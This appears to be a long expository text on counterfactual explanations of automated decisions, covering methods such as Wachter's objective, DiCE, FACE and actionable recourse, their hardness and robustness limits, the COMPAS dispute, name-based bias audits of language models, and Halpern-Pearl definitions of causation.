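The example also shows that raising λ brings the best candidate closer to the target. With a target of 100, the candidate falls short by 1/(20λ), so its income is 79 when λ is 0.05, 79.9 when λ is 0.5, and 79.99 when λ is 5. It never quite reaches 80, so someone has to aim slightly above the threshold or decide what counts as close enough. When Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give certain patients a risk score of 0.5 from a diabetes model, the counterfactuals they reported scored 0.51.

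Now suppose the MAD of savings is 20 instead of 5, perhaps because the reference cases include more retired people, some with large savings. Raising savings by 20 now has a distance of only 1, and the explanation becomes "if your savings had been £40,000", although the lender's rule and the applicant are the same. The old and new explanations are both true, but the search returns only the closer one. The MAD measures how much savings differ between people, which is a poor guide to how easily this applicant could save another £20,000. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for the people and the task.

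Squaring the scaled changes before adding them up spreads the change across features, because it penalizes one large change more than several small ones. If the MADs are 10 for income and 5 for savings, the closest counterfactual then raises income by 16 and savings by 4. In Wachter and colleagues' model of law students' grades, using squared changes with no scaling meant that one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, and another an average of −1.6. With absolute changes divided by the MAD, the earlier grades stayed as they were.

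### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Researchers were already using almost the same search to fool image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. DeepFool, one method for making such images, searches for the smallest change that alters the class, which Wachter and colleagues describe as "a counterfactual by a different name".

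Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in purpose and usually in distance. An attacker wants a change that people will overlook, and the standard methods make tiny changes to many pixels. An explanation has to change a few things that a person can recognise and name. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie just outside the range of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one, and that researchers would need better ways to describe real images before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

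Their objective does not enforce this. An applicant's income and savings are meaningful whatever values they take, but in a model with many features, the nearest input on the other side of the threshold may describe a person who could not exist.

### Several counterfactuals at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a whole set of counterfactuals together. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

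(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first two terms are averages of the penalties in Wachter and colleagues' objective. The third rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a matrix K whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart.

In the savings example, with MADs of 10 and 5, DiCE would average the scaled changes over the two features. The income option is then at a distance of 1 from the applicant, the savings option is at 2, and the two options are 3 apart. The off-diagonal entries of K are 1/4, and the determinant is 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. If both options count as fully successful, two copies of the income option score 0.5, while one of each scores 0.75 − 0.94 = −0.19. Lower scores are better,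 so DiCE would show the applicant both options.

DiCE also replaces the squared penalty for missing the target with one that falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold. A squared penalty keeps pulling the output towards y′ even after the decision has changed, which can lead to needlessly large changes to the input when y′ is a probability of 1. After the search, the program undoes small, unnecessary changes to numerical features.

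Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, using 500 cases at a time. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the team asked for ten per case, whereas simpler methods produced more duplicates or failures as the number requested rose. On the Lending Club loans, the numerical features varied up to eleven times as much between DiCE's counterfactuals as between those of the simpler methods. But DiCE's more varied counterfactuals were also further from the original case.

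Diverse suggestions can still be unrealistic. When a model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman would earn no more than $50,000, one of DiCE's counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE lets users fix some features and limit others, but someone has to specify these constraints. Researchers are still extending the method. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines the same determinant with a plausibility term, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on DiCE's definition.

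### Paths through well-populated regions

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, objected to the idea of the closest possible world itself. For a low-skilled mortgage applicant, the smallest change might be to double their salary, but they would first have to learn new skills. A search for the smallest change also tends to stop just past the threshold, where models are least reliable, so a borrower who follows the resulting advice may get the loan and then default.

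FACE finds both a counterfactual and a path to it from the original case. It treats each case in a dataset as a point and links points that are close together. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a penalty that grows as similar cases become rarer, for example the negative logarithm of the estimated density at the link's midpoint. Suppose a direct route has length 2 and crosses a region with a density of 0.01, giving it a weight of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. A detour of length 3 through a region with a density of 0.2 has a weight of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so FACE selects the detour. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight to a real case in the dataset that gets the desired decision, has enough similar cases around it and receives a sufficiently confident prediction.

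Users can rule out steps by deleting links. A lender might delete all links that lower a person's age, and an applicant who refuses to change jobs could have the links that require a job change deleted too.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset and on handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of real zeros that looked increasingly like an eight. Those tests show that the algorithm works as designed, but not that people can follow its routes. Each point on a route is usually a different person, observed once, so a dense chain of people with slightly higher salaries doesn't prove that anyone moved from one salary to the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the same approach and applies it to environmental quality.

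### Features that a person cannot change

When a search finds no usable change, its user may not know whether none exists or the search missed it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solved this problem for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They list the values each feature may take and the effort of moving to each. For instance, age cannot change, and "has a PhD" can only go from no to yes. An integer-programming solver, which handles choices among separate options, then either finds the permitted change that takes the least effort or proves that there is none. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second.

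"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" suggests giving refused applicants a list of alternative changes, called a flipset, each of which would reverse the decision. Its invented example has three: reduce the number of credit cards from five to three, cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

A proof that no permitted change exists is useful to an auditor as well. A linear model that uses only changeable features always leaves people some way to get a better decision, unless it gives everyone the same one. A single unchangeable feature can remove that guarantee. If a lender requires applicants to meet all its conditions and one concerns something they can't change, those who fail that condition will be refused whatever they do. Ustun and colleagues show that such a model may still be the most accurate one possible.

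These limits are right for advice, but they can distort an explanation of why the model made its decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The closest counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger. A search restricted to changeable features would instead report that they needed $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. That is true and possibly helpful, but it hides the role of age, which mattered most and might give the applicant grounds for a legal challenge. A bank could avoid this by running the search with the limits to give advice, then again without them to explain the decision.

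### Properties that cannot hold together

Amgoud and Cooper give a reason to doubt that a better distance or search method will eventually produce the one correct counterfactual. They consider methods that always return an answer, mention only values the case did not have, and alter the decision when those values are put in. They prove that every such method amounts to ranking all possible changes and reporting whichever comes top. Methods that minimise a distance differ only in the ranking, so someone always has to choose one, as with the choice of MAD for income and savings.

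They list nine desirable properties and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy in every case. For instance, no method can always return an answer, use only new values and guarantee a different decision whatever happens to the other features. In the savings example, an income of £80,000 leads to approval only if savings stay at £20,000, while an income of £100,000 is enough whatever the savings. The second statement is safer for someone who may have to spend their savings while looking for a better job, but some decisions have no counterfactual of this safer kind. Suppose a system approves people who have exactly one of two accounts, and refuses someone who has neither. Opening either account works only if the person doesn't also open the other.

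No method can guarantee explanations that are non-empty, identical for every case with the same decision, and limited to values the case lacks. A lender therefore can't count on finding one standard letter that tells every refused applicant about something they lack.

### How hard the search is

One run of the model is enough to check that a proposed change alters a decision, but checking that no smaller change would also alter it can take far longer. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results and added new ones in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found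 a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

| Model | Search for a single counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Easy |
| Perceptron (a weighted sum and a threshold) | Easy |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never lowers the output) | Easy |
| Neural network with ReLU units, the common type | NP-hard |
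| Nearest-neighbour model with yes-or-no features | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees, perceptrons or networks | NP-hard |

Extra requirements can make an easy search hard. For a perceptron, the search becomes NP-hard if each counterfactual must pass a plausibility check that uses a neural network. For a monotonic model, finding one counterfactual is easy but listing them all is not. Nobody has established how hard the search becomes when inputs affect one another.

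Artelt and colleagues prove that Wachter and colleagues' objective is hard even to approximate when the inputs are yes-or-no features. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, forests that average the outputs of their trees, and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs translate 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a search for a counterfactual, so a fast search with such a guarantee would also solve 3-SAT fast.

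These results describe the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Integer programming is also NP-hard in general, yet Ustun and colleagues' solver finished almost at once. The question is still largely open for continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. That seems right for advice, because an applicant can use a change that works even if a smaller one exists. But a lender that tells an applicant "this is the least you would have had to change" has no practical way to check that claim for most neural networks.

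### Similar applicants, opposite advice

People who are nearly identical should presumably get nearly identical explanations. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) show that this requirement can conflict with giving useful advice. They treat an explanation as an arrow from a person's present input. It is useful for recourse if, whenever the person could get a good enough result by moving at most a distance δ, the arrow points towards such a result. It is robust if it changes continuously, so that a tiny change in the input never makes it jump. They prove that, for nearly any way of measuring whether a result is good enough, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can have both properties.

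A made-up lender shows why. It makes small loans and large ones but refuses requests between £10,000 and £20,000, using a score that rises steadily as the amount moves away from £15,000 in either direction. Applicants can change their request by up to £6,000. Refused applicants who asked for less than £14,000 can therefore get a loan only by asking for less, and those who asked for more than £16,000 only by asking for more. Those in between can do either. The arrow must point down below £14,000 and up above £16,000, so somewhere in between it must either jump or shrink to zero. Where it is zero, it gives applicants no guidance even though they have two good options. A search for the smallest change would lower a £14,900 request by £4,900 and raise a £15,100 request by £4,900.

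Counterfactual methods that find the closest permitted change always satisfy the recourse condition, so their explanations change abruptly between some similar inputs. Attribution methods can instead fail the recourse condition. Fokkema and colleagues tested several, including LIME and SHAP, on a program that accepts a profile photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photograph, every method gave all the pixels nearly the same score, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

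The conflict doesn't arise if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that everything on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The closest counterfactual is then unique and changes continuously with the input, as it does for the rule that adds income and savings. But the conflict appears even with a simple quadratic formula, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models that are at all complex. Exact ties between two closest counterfactuals are usually rare, but everyone near a tie is affected, as the applicants on either side of £15,000 are.

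Fokkema and colleagues' most promising solution is to return all the useful directions instead of one. The applicants who asked for £14,900 and £15,100 would then both learn that they could ask for less or for more. This makes robustness easier to achieve but doesn't ensure it, because the option of asking for more still appears suddenly once a request reaches £14,000, though the advice to ask for less remains. They present the idea as preliminary, and DiCE does not fully implement it, since it returns a fixed number of counterfactuals from random starting points and may miss some options.

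## Evidence from past decisions and matched applications

Masking features and searching for the smallest change both require running the model repeatedly. People outside a company often can't run it, because the company keeps its software secret or has since replaced it. They may still be able to get records of the inputs and decisions in past cases, and sometimes they can submit applications of their own.

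### The most similar case that went the other way

The simplest counterfactual to get from records is the nearest unlike neighbour, the past case most like the applicant's among those that received the other decision. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes drawing on observed cases as the most reliable way to get a valid and plausible counterfactual. It is valid because the system gave that case the other decision, and plausible because the inputs come from a real case.

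The drawback of using real cases is that they usually differ in several features at once. Suppose a refused applicant earns £30,000, has £2,000 in savings, rents her home and started her job a year ago. The most similar approved applicant earns £34,000, has £5,000 in savings, owns his home and has had his job for three years. If the lender's program used only these four features, the pair shows that all four differences together were enough for approval, but not which of them she needed.

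Keane and Smyth, in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), therefore count a nearest unlike neighbour as "good" only if it differs from the case in at most two features. They compared every pair of cases in 20 standard datasets to find out how often such neighbours exist, and devised a way to make more of them. The method, explained in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), uses good pairs as templates. Suppose the records contain a refused and an approved applicant who differ only in debt and time in their job. For a new refused applicant who resembles the first, the program copies in the approved applicant's debt and time in the job, keeps her other details, and runs the model on the result. If the model still returns a refusal, the program tries the same two values from other approved applicants who resemble the approved one.

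*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) changes the applicant's file using values from the nearest unlike neighbour. The program copies each of the neighbour's differing values into the file separately, keeps the best of the resulting files, and repeats the process from there until the decision changes. Depending on the version, the best file is the one with the fewest changes, the shortest distance from the original or the greatest plausibility. A fourth version does no optimising. The program always finds an answer, because copying every value would reproduce the neighbour, whose decision is already known. In tests on 40 datasets, NICE did better than existing methods on all three criteria.

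Both techniques combine details from two people, so the result is less plausible than a real case. Checking it also requires running the model, so an investigator who has only records is limited to the original pairs.

### Matching and missing combinations

In lending records, applicants with missed payments may also tend to have high debt, so a simple comparison of refusal rates would mix the effects of the two. Statisticians have the same problem, called confounding, when they estimate the effect of a training course on earnings from records of who took it. People who took the course may differ from the others in ways that also affect their earnings. A common remedy is matching, which compares people who took the course with similar people who did not.

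If a computer program is deterministic and its records contain every input, then when two files differ in only one feature and got different decisions, that feature must have caused the difference, because there can be no hidden confounder. But if the records leave out an input, two files that look identical may differ in that input.

Exact matches are also scarce when there are many features, because even a large lender will have no record of most combinations. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici note in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that exact matching works best with a small number of features that each take few values.

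Collecting more records doesn't help if some combinations of inputs never occur in them. For example, the lender with the points system approves applicants whose only fault is missed payments, whereas under a rival account, the lender refuses everyone with missed payments. If every past applicant with missed payments also had high debt or a short history, the records can't show which account is correct.

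| File | Points rule | Rival rule | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments with high debt, a short history or both | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| No missed payments | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Missed payments alone | Approve | Refuse | No |

The two rules give the same decision on every record, and would do so on another ten thousand of the same kind. One new application with missed payments but low debt and a long history would distinguish them. Statisticians say that these records lack overlap, because no applicant with low debt and a long history had missed payments, so those applicants can't be compared with similar ones who had.

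Under the points rule, the applicant who had all three problems can get a loan by reducing her debt and waiting for her history to lengthen. Under the rival rule, those changes wouldn't be enough. Her nearest unlike neighbour is someone with high debt and a short history but no missed payments, which correctly suggests that having no missed payments would have been enough to change her decision. But only an approved applicant whose sole problem was missed payments could reveal the other explanation, {debt, short history}, and the records contain no such person.

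Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, propose computing attribution scores from records without running the model. They object to methods that mix different people's features, because the result may be impossible, such as someone who graduated from high school before being born. Their method, cohort Shapley, narrows the full set of records to those that resemble the applicant on one feature after another. Each feature's score is its Shapley value, which is the change in the group's average decision when the group is narrowed on that feature, averaged over all possible orders of the features.

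Suppose the lender's records contain seven files, one for each possible combination of the three problems (including none) except missed payments alone. Only the three files with missed payments were refused, so narrowing the group to those files raises the refusal rate from 3/7 to 1. For the applicant with all three problems, missed payments get a score of 11/21, and debt and the short history get 1/42 each. These scores are the same under both rules, because the method uses only the recorded decisions. Debt gets a little credit even under the rival rule, where the program never considers it, only because refusals are slightly more common among the files with high debt.

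Mase and colleagues consider this credit for unused features an advantage because it lets people examine how race relates to the output of a program that doesn't take race as an input. But such a score describes an association in the records, which several mechanisms could produce.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known attempt to infer a secret program's workings from its records concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The software turns a questionnaire about the defendant into scores from 1 to 10. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters couldn't run the software, so they used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them with public criminal records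 by name and date of birth.

The central test in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* was a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, which modelled the odds of getting a medium or high score instead of a low one. It included race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds by about 1.61.

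From this, ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. That figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later arrest. Under the formula, he has an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is black. For a white defendant with a 50% chance, the same coefficient implies a 62% chance for a black counterpart, only 23% higher. The main article went further, saying that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

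The article also compared pairs of defendants. In one pair, which *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) re-examines, a man with three priors got a low score, while a 22-year-old African-American charged with petty theft got a high one. Such a pair works like a nearest unlike neighbour and has the same weakness. The second man's age could also help explain his score, since ProPublica's own regression found that youth was the strongest predictor of a higher score.

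Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied with a 37-page critique arguing, among other things, that the regression was misspecified. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased. ProPublica defended the regression in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, arguing that age, sex, criminal history and even future offending could not explain the racial gap. But a regression can rule out these explanations only as its formula represents them, and ProPublica's formula divided age into just three groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

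Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, gave a rival account of how age affects Northpointe's scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the total by the same amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line when plotted against age, because they should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. Instead, on the raw scale behind the score for violent offending, each extra year lowered the minimum by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.026 after about 48.

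Age groups as broad as ProPublica's can make a tool look as if it depends on race when it doesn't. For example, a tool might rate everyone under 22 as higher risk and everyone from 22 to 24 as low risk. If 60% of the black defendants in the under-25 group are under 22, compared with 40% of the white defendants, then black defendants in this group are 50% more likely to be rated higher risk. A regression that includes their age only as "under 25" will attribute the gap to race. Race and age were correlated in the Broward data, so something similar could have happened there.

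Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. Including race reduced the average error by only 2 to 3%. For example, the linear model's error for the general score fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

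That conclusion may be too reassuring. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, and a small reduction is compatible with a noticeable gap between groups. If two equally large groups differed by 0.22 points on average, ignoring the difference would raise the linear model's error by about as much as leaving out race did. On the same scale, four years of age makes a difference of about 0.22 points for a defendant under 33.

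A bigger problem is that neither side had all the inputs. Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's data but still lacked many of the questionnaire items used to calculate the scores.

| Group of questions | Items available | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
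| Work and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

The COMPAS questionnaire asks, for instance, how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Answers to such questions may differ between racial groups, so the tool could produce a racial gap without receiving race as an input. Rudin and colleagues used race as a rough stand-in for the missing answers. They acknowledged that only the tool's designers could check their reconstruction.

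According to the rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Northpointe replied in 2020 that its guide described the score informally and did not cover how the software transforms variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the software does treat age non-linearly, and pointed out that the guide's "informal" description is an equation. Northpointe also objected that the models Rudin and colleagues had described as leaving out age still included age at first arrest. The researchers answered that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none.

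Northpointe also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Using the wrong input may therefore partly explain their original finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues seem right that ProPublica did not isolate the effect of race, but they didn't establish that stand-ins for race play no part in COMPAS scores. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) found good models for the same defendants that do not rely on race. Because those models predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, they show that a tool could do without race but not how COMPAS works. Someone with access to the software could have learned more by changing the answers about work and education in a sample of files and recording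 how much the scores changed.

The dispute about age doesn't affect another of ProPublica's findings, which doesn't rely on a regression. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This comparison doesn't explain the difference, and Rudin and colleagues report that a simple model based only on age is just as unfair by this measure.

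*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* points out that risk assessment tools inform decisions about people but do not make them. Even a complete account of the score would therefore not explain what happened to a defendant in court.

### Applications that differ in a name

Auditors who send in matched applications can test a whole decision, including the part people play in it. They can also create combinations of traits that past records lack. In the classic design, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that about 6.5% of the résumés with black-sounding names led to a callback, and that the rate was about 3.2 percentage points higher for white-sounding names. Since the two groups had equivalent résumés, a difference in experience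 can't explain the gap.

The result is good evidence that names affected callbacks, but because it is an average over many employers, it can't show that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant under another name. An auditor can make a closer comparison with a language model by giving it the same résumé under both names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models for racial bias, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured black-sounding names tended to favour female names as well.

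Other audits found different results, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, which used over 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. In another, advice was least favourable to black women across 42 prompt templates. A third found that hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but that the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt.

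The most sceptical result comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), who changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 36 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce about two false alarms on average even if names made no difference.

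Whether the model rated applications or ranked them mattered about as much as the applicants' demographic group. This may be because a model can give two equally good candidates the same rating but must put one first when ranking them. A slight preference that doesn't show in the ratings could then decide the order.

These results don't support a general claim that language models favour one group in hiring. An audit's findings apply to the models, prompts and names it used, so an employer who wants to know whether its system is biased would have to test that system with its own prompts.

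### Race or social class

A name can suggest more than race. If a black-sounding name is also more common among families with little education, an employer may react to the applicant's supposed social class. The audit then confounds race with class, even though it changes only the name. Similarly, an edit in an investigation of an AI agent can change more than the investigator intended.

An audit can separate the effects of race and class by varying both. Suppose that white-sounding names get callbacks 10% of the time if they are typical of well-educated families and 7% if they are typical of less-educated ones, while the rates for black-sounding names are 9% and 6%. An audit that compared only the first group with the last would find a gap of 4 points and might attribute all of it to race. Comparing all four groups shows that 3 points are associated with class and 1 with race.

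To look for a class effect in their results, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names by how much education the mothers of children with those names typically had. Applications with names associated with better-educated mothers did not clearly get more callbacks. This counts against class as the main explanation, but each group had only a few names, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

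Choosing better names is hard because employers have to recognise the race a name is meant to signal. Many may not recognise a name as black if it is common in well-educated black families, so a smaller gap could mean only that they didn't notice the applicant's race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, cites a 2017 study by Gaddis of which race people associate with the names used in audit studies.

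Auditors can easily test many cues on language models. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group, in a study that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also reviews. The cues' effects on the models' responses overlapped only partly, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. If the models were responding only to group membership, and recognised it equally well from every cue, the results should have been much more alike. Some of the cues must therefore have conveyed something else, or conveyed the group less clearly.

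How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name loses it whether the employer associated the name with race or class. But someone who wants to prevent this needs to know which association mattered, because hiding names would not help much if the address and school on the résumé suggest the same class.

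## When a changed input counts as a cause

Masking, searching and matched applications all compare a decision with the one that a different input would have produced. A difference between the two usually means that the input caused the decision. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the input played no part, because an input can contribute to a decision that would have been the same without it.

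### The but-for test

In its simplest form, the but-for test counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers use it to ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces most recent definitions of what caused a particular event back to it.

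The refused applicant has 6 points, 4 of them for missed payments, and 5 are enough for refusal. Missed payments therefore pass the test, while high debt and the short credit history, worth 1 point each, both fail. Taken literally, the test implies that neither contributed to the refusal, yet she would have got the loan if both had been removed. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when two or more causes are present and each is enough for the outcome given the rest, so removing only one doesn't change the outcome.

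The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They defined actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Their definition applies the but-for test in altered circumstances, so that the test doesn't miss one cause because another is present. To test debt, one changes the applicant's credit history to a long one. She then has 5 points with high debt and 4 with low debt, so the decision depends on debt, and debt counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, her short history is also a cause. Further conditions rule out some alterations, because otherwise too many things would count as causes.

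Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. An investigator may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but may not change them. A set of variables X with values x is then an actual cause of an outcome if

- X had the values x and the outcome happened,
- the outcome would not have happened with X set to some other values while certain other variables, possibly none, kept their actual values, and
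- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Debt alone is no longer a cause, because the applicant's actual credit history is short. Debt and the short history together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

| Definition | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
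| Halpern, 2015 | Cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

The causes in the last row are {missed payments} and {debt, short history}, which are also her two irreducible sets. They match because the 2015 definition and the definition of an irreducible set are equivalent when a causal model contains only the decision and some yes-or-no inputs that do not affect one another.

Halpern had good reason to forbid changes to other variables. In one standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The earlier definitions make the antidote a cause of the person's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Halpern accepts that intuitions may differ even about this verdict, and knows of no convincing way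 to show that any definition of causation is the right one.

Whether an input counts as a cause also depends on how much of the program's inner workings the causal model includes. Suppose the lender sends a standard refusal to people with exactly 5 points and a final refusal, which bars them from reapplying for a year, to people with 6. The applicant got a final refusal and no standard one. If we hold "no standard refusal" fixed and remove her debt, she has 5 points but gets neither refusal, so debt becomes a cause by itself. Halpern defends this kind of result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about.

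A program may also stop before it reaches a second reason for its decision. For example, a lender's program might refuse anyone with a bankruptcy or a missed payment and check for bankruptcy first. If an applicant has both, it refuses her without running the second check. Removing either fault alone would not change the decision, as in overdetermination, but here only the bankruptcy caused the refusal. Philosophers call this preemption. Halpern's definition sensibly identifies the bankruptcy as the cause if the causal model includes the second check. When we remove the bankruptcy while holding fixed that the second check rejected nobody, the refusal disappears. But someone who can only change inputs cannot tell this program from one that runs both checks at once.

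### How necessary and how sufficient

Actual causation is a yes-or-no judgment about one case. Pearl also defined two probabilities of causation, which measure how often a feature matters. Let Yₓ be the decision after an intervention sets feature X to x. The value x means that a fault such as high debt is present, and x′ means that it is absent. The decision y is a refusal, and y′ is an approval.

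- The probability of necessity is P(Yₓ′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y). Among refused people who have the fault, it is the share whom the lender would have approved without it.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′). Among approved people who lack the fault, it is the share whom the lender would have refused with it.

For a stored program, one can find both by editing the files and counting. The table below shows the results for the points system, assuming all eight possible files are equally common.

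| Measure | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Two of the eight files combine high debt with a refusal. Removing the debt reverses the refusal in the file with a long credit history but not in the one with a short history, so the necessity of debt is 1/2. These figures are averages over many files. For the applicant with all three faults, whose whole file is known, the necessity of debt is zero.

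*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compares attribution scores with counterfactuals using two similar measures, taken from Halpern's work. Among cases with the same feature value and the same output, α is the share in which the feature is a cause of that output. If only but-for causes count, α equals Pearl's probability of necessity. β is the share of all cases in which setting the feature to its present value produces the present output. Unlike Pearl's sufficiency, β includes cases that would have had that output anyway. One of the paper's examples matches the lender's points system with every number divided by ten. In that example, β is 3/4 for missed payments and 1/2 for debt, so no single feature guarantees a refusal.

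They argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure how far a feature is sufficient. To test whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient, they took 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. They used DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues to search first for counterfactuals that changed only one highly ranked feature, and then for ones that changed anything except that feature.

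On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing one of the top three alone changed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always changed it. Locking a top feature made practically no difference on two of the datasets, so that feature was not sufficient to preserve the decision. Lending Club's loans were a partial exception because one feature, the company's grade for each loan, dominated the model. Even so, higher-ranked features tended to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones.

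The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, because changing seventeen features can do more than changing one. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and a yes-or-no feature has only one other value. Still, the result shows that changing a highly ranked feature won't necessarily help.

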